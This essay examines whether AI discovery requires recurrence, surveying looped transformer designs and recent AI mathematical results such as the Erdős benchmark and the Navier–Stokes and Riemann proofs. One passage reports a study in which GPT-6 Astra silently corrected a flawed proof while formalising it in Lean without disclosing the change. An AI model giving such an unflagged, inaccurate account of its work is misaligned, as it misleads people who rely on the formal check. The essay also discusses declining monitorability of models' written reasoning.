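Longer loops have done better on puzzles. Wang and colleagues (2025) built the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM), a network with 27 million weights, and trained it on about 1,000 examples per task. It has two recurrent parts, one that updates quickly and one that updates slowly, in imitation of the brain. An outer loop feeds the network's state back in so that it can refine its answer several times. They reported a score of 40.3%, remarkable for such a small network in 2025, on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

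ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, measured HRM's accuracy at 32% on its hidden set, then removed parts of the design to test which ones mattered. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that an ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five points of the two-speed design. The outer loop mattered much more, with a single round of refinement raising accuracy by 13 points over none. Training with refinement also improved the network's answers when it could not refine them afterwards.

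This last result supports both sides of the argument about recurrence. The loop clearly helped, but part of its benefit ended up in the weights, so the network could use it in a single run. Networks that learn chess from a search program's choices benefit from search in much the same way.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the design further with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. TRM runs three cycles per round of refinement, each updating a scratch vector six times and then the answer once. That comes to 2 × 7 × 3 = 42 layers per round, or 672 over the maximum of 16 rounds. TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It solved 87% of very difficult Sudoku puzzles, against 55% for HRM. Using four layers with fewer updates lowered the Sudoku score to about 80%, so a small block run more often generalized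 better from limited data than a larger block run less often.

Hard Sudoku puzzles are a good case for premise 3, but these networks learn one kind of puzzle at a time. ARC Prize found that HRM got most of its ARC score from training on the example grids that came with the test puzzles, and that training on other puzzles added fairly little. HRM and TRM show that loops can make learning more efficient when data are scarce, but both networks lack the broad knowledge that a scientist or a language model brings to a new problem.

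### Why released models loop so little

Developers of general language models have mostly chosen very short loops. The table uses Raschka's counts for released models, with Geiping and colleagues' research model in the last row.

| Model | Distinct blocks | Blocks in the loop | Passes | Total block applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4 | 78 | 28 | 2 | 106 |
| Dory1.0 4B | 36 | 20 | 2 | 56 |
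| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | 12 | 3 | 48 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 32 | 132 |

The Nanbeige team tried more than two passes and found only marginal improvement, while training became much slower and less stable. Extra passes also take more memory. Ouro's four passes need 1.5 MiB of cache for every token, so a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes nearly 15 GiB. Ouro's developers found that keeping only the last pass's cache while generating text cut memory use to a quarter with little loss in performance. This conflicts with what the Nanbeige team found when it shared the cache, though the two teams did so in different ways.

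A looped model usually beats an ordinary one with the same number of weights, but this comparison can overstate the benefit of looping because the looped model also does more computation. The Nanbeige model scored 53.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while its unlooped predecessor scored 36.2%. The new model also trained on more and better text, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the loop. Other researchers compare models of the same depth and width, so the looped model does about the same computation with fewer weights. In the designs that *Loopback Transformer* (2026) lists, the looped versions have 56–58% as many transformer weights as the standard ones.

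*SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka summarises, comes closest to a fair comparison of looped and ordinary models. Its looped models run the middle half of their blocks twice. To offset the extra computation, the researchers made the blocks narrower. They restored the total number of weights by adding experts, alternative feedforward networks of which each token uses only a few, and kept the caches about the same size. They fitted curves to results from experiments with up to 54 billion weights and estimated that looped models needed 6.8–18% less training computation than ordinary ones to predict text equally well.

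These savings are modest, though still worthwhile for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. They also depend on model size. In the Mixture-of-Recursions experiments, ordinary transformers did best at 135 million weights, and the looped design caught up only in larger models. The SMELT estimate is based on how well models predict text, so we can't tell from it whether loops especially help with long reasoning.

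Some evidence suggests that loops help reasoning more than knowledge. Raschka describes a 2025 experiment that measured the two separately. Looping barely changed how much information a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step mathematical problems. Geiping and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their looped model was weak on questions that required recalling scientific facts, but its score rose from 38.2% to 49.2% when the prompt supplied a relevant fact. This is what one would expect if weights store knowledge and repeated passes help the model use it.

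### Loops compared with written steps

In theory, an internal loop can do the same computation as a chain of thought. Saunshi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a transformer can reproduce T written steps by looping T times, given enough blank positions to hold the intermediate results. Zhou and Lu's construction, mentioned earlier, can split the computation between loops and written steps.

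Looping has an advantage over chain of thought when many steps can happen at once. For example, suppose a circuit has 1,023 logic gates arranged in ten levels, and each gate needs only results from the level below. A looped transformer can give each gate its own position and evaluate a whole level per round, so it needs about ten rounds. A chain of thought that writes one gate's output per token needs 1,023 tokens. This also explains why a number of loops proportional to log n is enough to track the cups, while the same number of written tokens adds very little.

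If the gates form a single line, this advantage disappears, because the loop needs about as many rounds as the chain needs tokens. Language models routinely write a thousand tokens, but none of the released models in the table makes more than four passes. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or to Loop?*, also identify an advantage of writing tokens. A model can choose its tokens partly at random, so it can sample different lines of reasoning, while a standard loop follows the same path every time. This sampling helps with problems that call for estimates or varied attempts.

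A loop and a chain of thought can differ in memory even when they perform the same number of steps. The loops in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* compress their state, which limits how much they can remember. Suppose a model runs 2,000 experiments, each with a yes-or-no result, and has to remember all the results. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible records, but a loop whose state holds 1,000 bits can distinguish only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, however many rounds it runs. A chain of thought could record the results in about 114 tokens at 17.6 bits each.

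A loop with too little memory can sometimes recompute a result when it needs it, if the question is still available, but it can't recompute the outcome of an experiment. Most looped language models have more memory than this example suggests, because they keep a separate vector for every token in the text. For a question of 100 tokens, with vectors of 10,000 sixteen-bit numbers, that makes 16 million bits. But this memory stays the same size however long the loop runs, while a written record grows with every step. Someone working on a theory for a year accumulates results, as Darwin did in his notebooks, so a loop of fixed size would still need an outside record for such work.

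### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the news site The Information reported, based on inside information, that the model uses recurrent depth. Raschka notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed the report, and nobody outside the company can inspect the model's weights. He still thinks the report is very probably right, partly because looping had already shown promise in published research.

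Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's in response to what he called "confused reporting". He neither confirmed nor denied a loop. His statement would fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4, or a stack like GPT-4's with some or all of its layers running twice. It would fit a loop of dozens of rounds only if the stack were far shallower than GPT-4's. So even if The Information is right, OpenAI has used looping to add at most a modest amount of depth.

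Raschka attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training methods and data. He also notes that Astra still writes intermediate reasoning before it answers. Astra's results on research problems are therefore poor evidence that discovery needs a long internal loop.

Some people worry that internal loops will make models' reasoning harder to read. Astra's system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, reports that its written reasoning is somewhat harder to monitor than its predecessor's, mainly because it is shorter and less informative. Raschka argues that more capable models often write less because they make fewer mistakes, so looping isn't necessarily the cause. Pachocki agrees that the ability to monitor written reasoning is fragile and getting worse, but says the reasons don't depend on changes in architecture.

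### GLM-5.4 and whether to loop from the start

The clearest case of looping in a large commercial model is GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on 23 November 2026. Z.ai started with GLM-5, which has 750 billion weights, and trained it further so that 28 of its 78 layers run twice. The company says the result is comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), reports that the company had not published full benchmark results and that no independent tests existed. In the controlled comparison that Z.ai described, adding a loop to a smaller model, with 30 billion weights, noticeably improved it and used about 10% more total training computation.

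Z.ai had to limit the computing resources used by the second pass. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâda ezber bozan mimari*, the model reuses most of the first pass's stored attention data and builds a new cache only for nearby text. Another mechanism controls how much the second pass changes each token's vector, so difficult tokens can change more, though every token gets the same two passes. Z.ai is now studying loops that run longer on harder problems, as Inc. Russia reports, and plans a larger model with more depth.

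Z.ai says the loop reduced the reasoning tokens GLM-5.4 needed by 10–14% on some benchmarks. The second pass raises the number of layers applied to each token from 78 to 106, about 36%. If both figures apply to the same problem, each answer takes 17–22% more layer applications in total. So the loop seems to have replaced a small part of the written reasoning and added some computation of its own. The model still does most of its reasoning in text, and Z.ai admits that the model sometimes spends too long rechecking its conclusions.

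Z.ai and the Nanbeige team give opposite advice on how to train looped models. Z.ai found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary transformers given the same amount of computation, and that converting a trained model worked better. The Nanbeige team found that training from scratch was significantly better than conversion. *SMELT* adds to the disagreement, because its looped models did slightly better than ordinary ones with the same amount of computation.

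Each team's results may be correct for the designs it tried. Nanbeige repeats its whole stack, so every block has to handle both fresh input and the output of block 22. A network that learned without a loop may adapt badly to that. GLM-5.4 repeats only middle layers and has extra mechanisms to control the second pass. The teams may also count costs differently, since a company that already owns a trained model can treat most of that model's cost as already paid. The Nanbeige report contains no figures for its comparison, so outsiders can't check whether the budgets were equal.

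If Z.ai is right, a network can do nearly all its learning without an internal loop and gain a short one later with about 10% more training. That would count against the strictest view, that recurrence must be present during training. It wouldn't settle whether a network trained from the start with a much longer loop, on problems that need one, would learn something different. Nobody has published such an experiment with a large general model.

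## What AI discoveries show about the need for search

Since 2025, AI systems have found previously unknown mathematical results. Researchers can study these discoveries to learn where the iteration took place. It may have been in the text a model wrote while reasoning, in an outside program that called the model repeatedly, or in the decisions of people who redirected the work. Some developers also sample many separate answers and keep the best, which needs no recurrence between answers.

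### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to improve a computer program over many rounds. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

As *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains, a user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a starting program and a scoring function that the system can't change. Suppose the user wants to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Each round then has five steps:

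1. The system picks one of the programs it has stored and puts it into a prompt, along with the problem description and some other programs that scored well.
2. A language model reads the prompt and proposes a change to the program.
3. The system runs the changed program, which outputs a position and a radius for each circle.
4. The scoring function checks that no circles overlap or stick out of the square, and adds up the radii.
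5. The system stores the new program with its score, which affects how likely later rounds are to build on it.

Novikov and colleagues (2025) measured what the loop contributes to their system, AlphaEvolve, by switching it off. The model then received the same starting program every time, so its attempts couldn't build on each other. The full system got better results on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem.

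*CodeEvolve* (2025) tested an open-source system on AlphaEvolve's benchmark problems using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open-weight model. The paper compared the full method with a plainer form of evolution and with repeated sampling from the same prompt and starting program. In packing 32 circles, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's result. In packing 26 circles, the plainer evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full method.

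This is good evidence that building on earlier attempts helps with such problems. It also counts against the strictest view of recurrence. Qwen3-Coder-30B passes each token once through an ordinary stack of layers, but it helped find a better packing than AlphaEvolve's because an outside program fed its results back to it.

More rounds don't always help, however, because a system can lack new ideas to try. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a similar system working on a molecular prediction task. When it relied on what the language model already knew, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.797, and the best program was only one revision away from the starting one, even though the system had plenty of chances to iterate. When it could also search the scientific literature, the score reached 0.815 after five generations.

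AlphaEvolve's tasks also suit evolution unusually well. A slightly better packing gets a slightly higher score, so nearly every attempt gives the system useful feedback. Even so, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* warns that the process can get stuck in loops where the score creeps up by chance without real progress. People often work out what they should have asked for only after seeing some results, and then change the experiment, which adds a slower loop around the automatic one.

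### AlphaProof and the AI co-mathematician

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which software can check that each step follows from the ones before. A neural network generates possible next steps, and a tree search like AlphaZero's explores them.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate Google system solved a fourth. Some solutions took up to three days, while the students had nine hours in total. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations and trained on its attempts at them. This loop updated its weights while it worked, which neither a longer chain of thought nor a looped transformer does.

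Google's AI co-mathematician has a looser structure. It runs several lines of investigation in parallel, puts the work through cycles of review, and gives the model tools. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tested it on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), the system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, including three that no AI system had solved before. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, scored 19%.

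The gain shows how much a system can add to a fixed model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of iteration. The co-mathematician almost certainly used far more computation per problem than the base model, and part of the gain may come from several independent attempts. Newer models also caught up quickly. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected, 43-problem version of the set. A better model can evidently make up for the lack of a system around it, although Astra still reasons at length in text before it answers.

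### One model, two scores

The software around a model can greatly affect its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Budd and Scarfe note that the design targets "exploration, goal-setting, and interactive planning". In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the programs that pass the puzzle to the model and the model's moves back to the puzzle. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text the model can read at each step.

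The weights were the same both times, so the 37-point gap must come from the harness. Both harnesses let Astra act, get the result and act again, so the gap seems to measure the value of carrying the right information from one round to the next, not the value of having a loop. An agent that loses track of what it tried an hour ago can run for many rounds and learn little from them. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models from different companies, but the higher one is the better guide to what Astra can do.

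### Sixty-eight problems from Paul Erdős

Companies usually announce only their successes, so nobody knows how often AI systems fail on open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to measure this in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He included only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

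Five models each got one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, without internet access or human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
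|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Repeated sampling contributed to the last two. If an attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds. But sampling did not help with most of the set. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the first run, and produced three more solutions than that run did.

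Each success also took at least five hours, in which the agent wrote part of a proof, ran the checker and revised. Nobody has measured how many of those steps depended on each other. The agent could hand tasks to subagents working in parallel. Its six solutions to problem 74 used three different arguments, so a search doesn't have to find one particular chain of steps.

The elaborate parts of the agent may not matter much. Adamczewski and Bloom report that on a related benchmark of 492 conjectures about number sequences, adding subagents, a persistent memory and a library of papers to a basic agent with minimal tools made no difference to accuracy. The basic agent already had a loop, since it could act, see what happened and try again. Once a model has that loop, extra components may help on some tasks and not on others, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with those for the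 AI co-mathematician and ARC-AGI-3.

The scores probably understate what the models can do in mathematics, because the models also have to write the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The written proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

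In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, with many of the solutions coming from that release. The unreleased model is probably much better than Astra, but the proofs alone don't show how much searching it did to find them.

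### Ten thousand agents and one problem

OpenAI has given more detail about its best-known result, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

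OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal model, "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", had proved that it can. A group of about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started and used roughly 130 billion tokens on this problem.

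If 10,000 agents shared those tokens evenly, each wrote about 13 million in 88 hours, or 41 a second. Messages between agents can't fit more sequential steps into that time, so the longest chain of dependent steps was probably around 13 million tokens. The agents together wrote about 10,000 times that many, so most of the work was done in parallel. The chain was still much longer than a single pass, and longer even than an ordinary chain of thought of perhaps 10,000 tokens.

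OpenAI's staff supplied another loop by directing the agents' work. They tried the agents on several problems at once. When about 100 agents solved a similar question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it and gave them the new result. They steered different groups towards different approaches and used a coding tool to help collect each group's most useful ideas, which they shared with the others. They also switched to a further trained version of the model partway through. The successful group had received this kind of guidance, so the published account doesn't show whether the agents would have succeeded alone.

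OpenAI also had a valuable hint, as its staff began the work after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour came from the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the two had worked on related questions for almost a year with the help of AI models, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Knowing that a problem has probably been solved makes it much easier to decide where to use 130 billion tokens.

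Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI's model benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge had put into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work. In September, it thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models, but couldn't rule this out. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts.

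The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, came from a closer partnership between a person and a model. Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026. According to his account in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Anthropic's model Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

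### What has passed a check

The table shows the status of four of the largest claims as of late November 2026. It is based on Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* and, for Yang–Mills, Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the prize problem requires proving that the theory is mathematically sound and predicts no massless particles.

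| Claim | Announced by | What has passed a check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean proof | Clay's review |
| Soundness of Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI, 26 October | Lean proof, accepted by five physicists on 10 November | The 1,147-page written proof, and the part about massless particles |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, 20 November | Lean proof, certified on 21 November | A written version that people can read |
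| Navier–Stokes with no outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November | No full check is possible yet | A data file needed for a key step |

The Riemann proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, has had the most thorough public check. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs checked the proof itself.

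Doubts about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof mainly concern what it settles. In the proof, an outside force acts on the fluid, which Clay's wording of the problem allows. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". Clay has said the problem has "apparently been settled", but it considers a solution only after at least two years in print.

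A successful Lean check also doesn't show that the original written proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof.

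Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between OpenAI's written proof and the Lean version. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They conclude that the Lean code can't be used to verify the written proof, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatches also mean that neither document is necessarily a record of how the agents found the result.

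### Exploring a space or changing it

None of these results clearly changes the rules of a conceptual space, in Boden's terms, though it is too early to say for the largest ones.

The best-understood results look like exploration. Problem 1 on Bloom's list, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The powers of two have this property. For example, the totals of 1, 2, 4 and 8 cover every number up to 15 without a repeat. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also has the property, and its largest member is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra used linear algebra to construct sets that prove there is no such fraction. Bloom then found that the argument looked more natural in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

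Astra's result overturned a belief that Erdős had held for most of his life, but it used standard tools to answer a question in its original terms. Problem 74 is similar. Erdős had expected a certain kind of network to exist, and Astra used an argument that Adamczewski and Bloom call elementary to prove that it can't. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also claimed a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. If the disproof is correct, computer scientists will have to change many of their beliefs, but they won't need a new idea of what an algorithm is.

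The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. According to Mint, the physicist Edward Witten saw great complexity in Balaban's programme but no obvious obstacle, and thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. Witten is describing a huge exploratory search. He guesses that the other half of the problem, where no such earlier work exists, is "pretty far off".

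The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs may contain deeper changes that nobody has recognised yet. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page paper, although mathematicians believe the proof is correct. Adamczewski and Bloom say that even experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones, and that a small change to existing methods, which everyone had missed, may be enough to solve a famous problem.

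In all these cases, though, people had fixed the question and the standard of success beforehand. A proof in Lean can define new concepts, but it has to prove a statement that somebody else wrote. Lobachevsky and Bolyai had to decide that a geometry without Euclid's fifth axiom was worth having, and none of these AI systems had to make that kind of decision.

### Where answers are hard to check

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still doubt that AI systems can search in general. The systems did best where software can recognise a right answer. There, a model's flawed arguments do little harm, even by the thousand, because the software rejects them, but most research has no such checker.

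*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two case studies in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. The agents could iterate freely, so limits on iteration don't explain the failures. They seem to have lacked the judgement to tell which results were worth pursuing. However, two cases are very few, and newer models may do better.

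Budd and Scarfe give a general version of this objection. They argue that a creative person narrows the search by taste, a sense of what works that they may be unable to explain. On their account, AI systems can often recognise a good solution but generate mediocre ones, and much of the recent progress has therefore come from constraints added from outside. Lean, AlphaEvolve's scoring function and Alpöge's choice of approach are examples.

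But results since Budd and Scarfe published their essay in January 2026 make the objection harder to sustain for mathematics. Lean can reject a false step, but it can't suggest which lemma to prove next. There are too many possible lemmas for blind guessing to produce a long proof, and no person guided the choice on the Erdős problems, so the models must have some ability of their own to pick promising ones.

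Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark tests only the ability to solve problems that people have already found, not the ability to choose them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". Some AI results also depended on a person asking the question. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presented ten results on long-standing problems. The post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, on the blog thezvi, notes that two older models later proved one of them in an ordinary chat window. The older models were therefore already capable of proving it, or at least needed little more than a prompt telling them which problem was worth the effort.

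### Telling the model apart from the search

None of these cases shows how much of a discovery came from the model and how much from the search around it. OpenAI has not published the architecture of Astra or of the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra may run some of its layers twice. So even when an agent works alone, outsiders can't tell whether it looped only through the text it generated or also inside the model. The number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help also differ from case to case, and companies often don't report them.

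An experiment could separate these factors. It would test several open-weight models of different quality, none with an internal loop, on unsolved tasks that software can score. Each model would get the same number of tokens per task, say ten million, but would use them in different ways.

| Method | Attempts or rounds | Tokens in each | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 10,000 | 1,000 | Nothing |
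| Medium chains of thought | 100 | 100,000 | Nothing |
| Long chains of thought | 10 | 1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Evolution, as in AlphaEvolve | 10,000 | 1,000 | Earlier programs with their scores |
| Evolution with shuffled scores | 10,000 | 1,000 | Earlier programs with the wrong scores |

If learning from results matters, evolution should do better with real scores than with shuffled ones, which give the model as much to read but no useful feedback. If long chains of dependent steps matter, ten long chains should beat a hundred medium ones. If a good enough model can replace search, the gap between answers without reasoning and the best of the other methods should shrink as models improve. In chess, better networks came close to older programs that used search, but the best engines still gained from searching.

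Adamczewski and Bloom have called for part of this experiment, a systematic measurement of how the number of solutions grows with the budget for each attempt and with the number of attempts. Their code and problem statements are public, but their 68 problems are too hard for this experiment. Four of the five models they tested solved none, and methods can't be compared if they all score zero. It would be more useful to start with circle packing and the other AlphaEvolve tasks, because even weak models make some progress on them.

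## Whether machines must work the way human creators do

Even if every major human discovery came from a long search, that wouldn't show that an AGI needs recurrence, because other methods might also work. The argument also needs a reason to think that no other method is practical.

### Steps that come from the brain

Human creators take some steps because the problem requires them. For example, they must run an experiment before they can interpret its results. They take other steps, such as trying ideas one at a time or rereading what they have forgotten, only because human memory is limited. A machine with a larger working memory may be able to skip those steps.

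LeCun and Manyika (2026) point out in *Learning Abstractions* that mathematicians could once make a career of filling in tables of logarithms, and that in science fiction such as Isaac Asimov's, people tested a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral. Computers now do both easily. LeCun also mentions the $30 gadget that beats its owner at chess. But chess programs of that kind search through far more positions than a person could, so a machine that works differently from people doesn't necessarily search less.

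The human case is still evidence. People are the only beings known to have founded a science, so an engineer who copies their methods at least starts with something that works. That is a good reason to try long reasoning and search first, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. That would take an argument about the problems themselves. Complexity theory has such arguments, but they apply better to working out an idea's consequences than to finding the idea.

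### Planning with a world model

LeCun thinks that a machine must search when it meets a new problem. In a lecture in April, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, contrasted two ways to build an agent. One maps the current situation directly to an action, which he says is how agents based on language models work. The other plans, using a world model W that predicts how an action a will change the state s of the world:

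sₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ).

To plan n actions, the system applies W n times, feeding each prediction into the next. It then adjusts the actions to bring the final state closer to the goal without breaking safety limits, and predicts again. If a plan has 50 actions and the system revises it 200 times, W runs 10,000 times in a row.

Planning at several levels can shorten this chain. Someone at New York University who wants to go to Paris first plans to reach the airport and catch a flight, then works out how to get a taxi. If the trip has ten steps, each divided into ten smaller steps, and each of those into ten small actions, the full plan has 1,000 actions. But the traveller can set off after planning ten steps at each level, or 30 in all.

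LeCun says that searching for an answer to a new problem is "absolutely crucial" and that pure language models don't do it. He allows that some systems generate many texts and pick the best, which he considers a very primitive kind of search. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him calling chain of thought "a very, very inefficient way" to approach reasoning. This objection is about cost, so a company can address it by spending more, at least up to a point.

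LeCun also thinks the search should use abstract vectors rather than language, because "that is the way humans operate". This assumes that machines must work the way humans do, which is the claim he needs to defend. His better reason is that nobody can compute a useful probability for every possible next frame of a video, so a robot in a kitchen has to predict a simpler description of what will happen. That reason applies less to mathematics, which already consists of symbols and where language models have done especially well. In his slides, LeCun himself asks why AI can win a mathematics olympiad but can't clear the dinner table.

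One of his examples suggests that planning isn't the main part of a discovery. Seen from Earth, some planets appear to move backwards at times. Astronomers needed complicated rules to describe this until they started treating Earth as another planet orbiting the Sun. In LeCun's design, the network learns how to represent the world during training, and the planner then uses that representation. Copernicus's change of view would therefore count as learning, though LeCun also wants systems to correct their world models when a prediction fails.

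### Searching for programs

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, wants a machine to write a short program for each new problem. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, his proposed system would use deep learning to suggest promising program pieces and a symbolic search to assemble them. It would save useful new pieces in a library for later problems. With 1,000 pieces in the library, there are 10¹⁵ ways to fill a program with five slots. If a network narrows each slot to ten candidates, only 100,000 combinations remain.

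In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested program search without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with an earlier neural system, it scored 31.53% on a contest leaderboard. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the puzzle sets differ, but Case and Danger conclude that the combination works better than either part alone.

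In his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had "plateaued on true generalization". When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in spring 2026, leading models scored below 1% on it, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported his view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September. That is real progress by Chollet's standard, but it doesn't contradict his claim about pretraining, because Astra also reasons at length.

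Astra seems to have done some of what Chollet and other advocates of symbolic methods want. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's observation that the model wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each game, with details such as the current level and the lengths of its mechanisms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, finds this extraordinarily vindicating. He has a point, since search works better with an exact description that the searcher can revise. But as far as outsiders know, OpenAI didn't build a separate symbolic component, so a language model may be able to learn to work this way by itself.

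### A table of every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour by looking up each reply. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever the other person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and types its next line. Block thought the machine had no intelligence of its own, and that any intelligence in its answers was the programmers'.

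If only results count, intelligent behaviour does not always require iteration at the time of use, because a big enough lookup table would pass any test its makers had prepared for.

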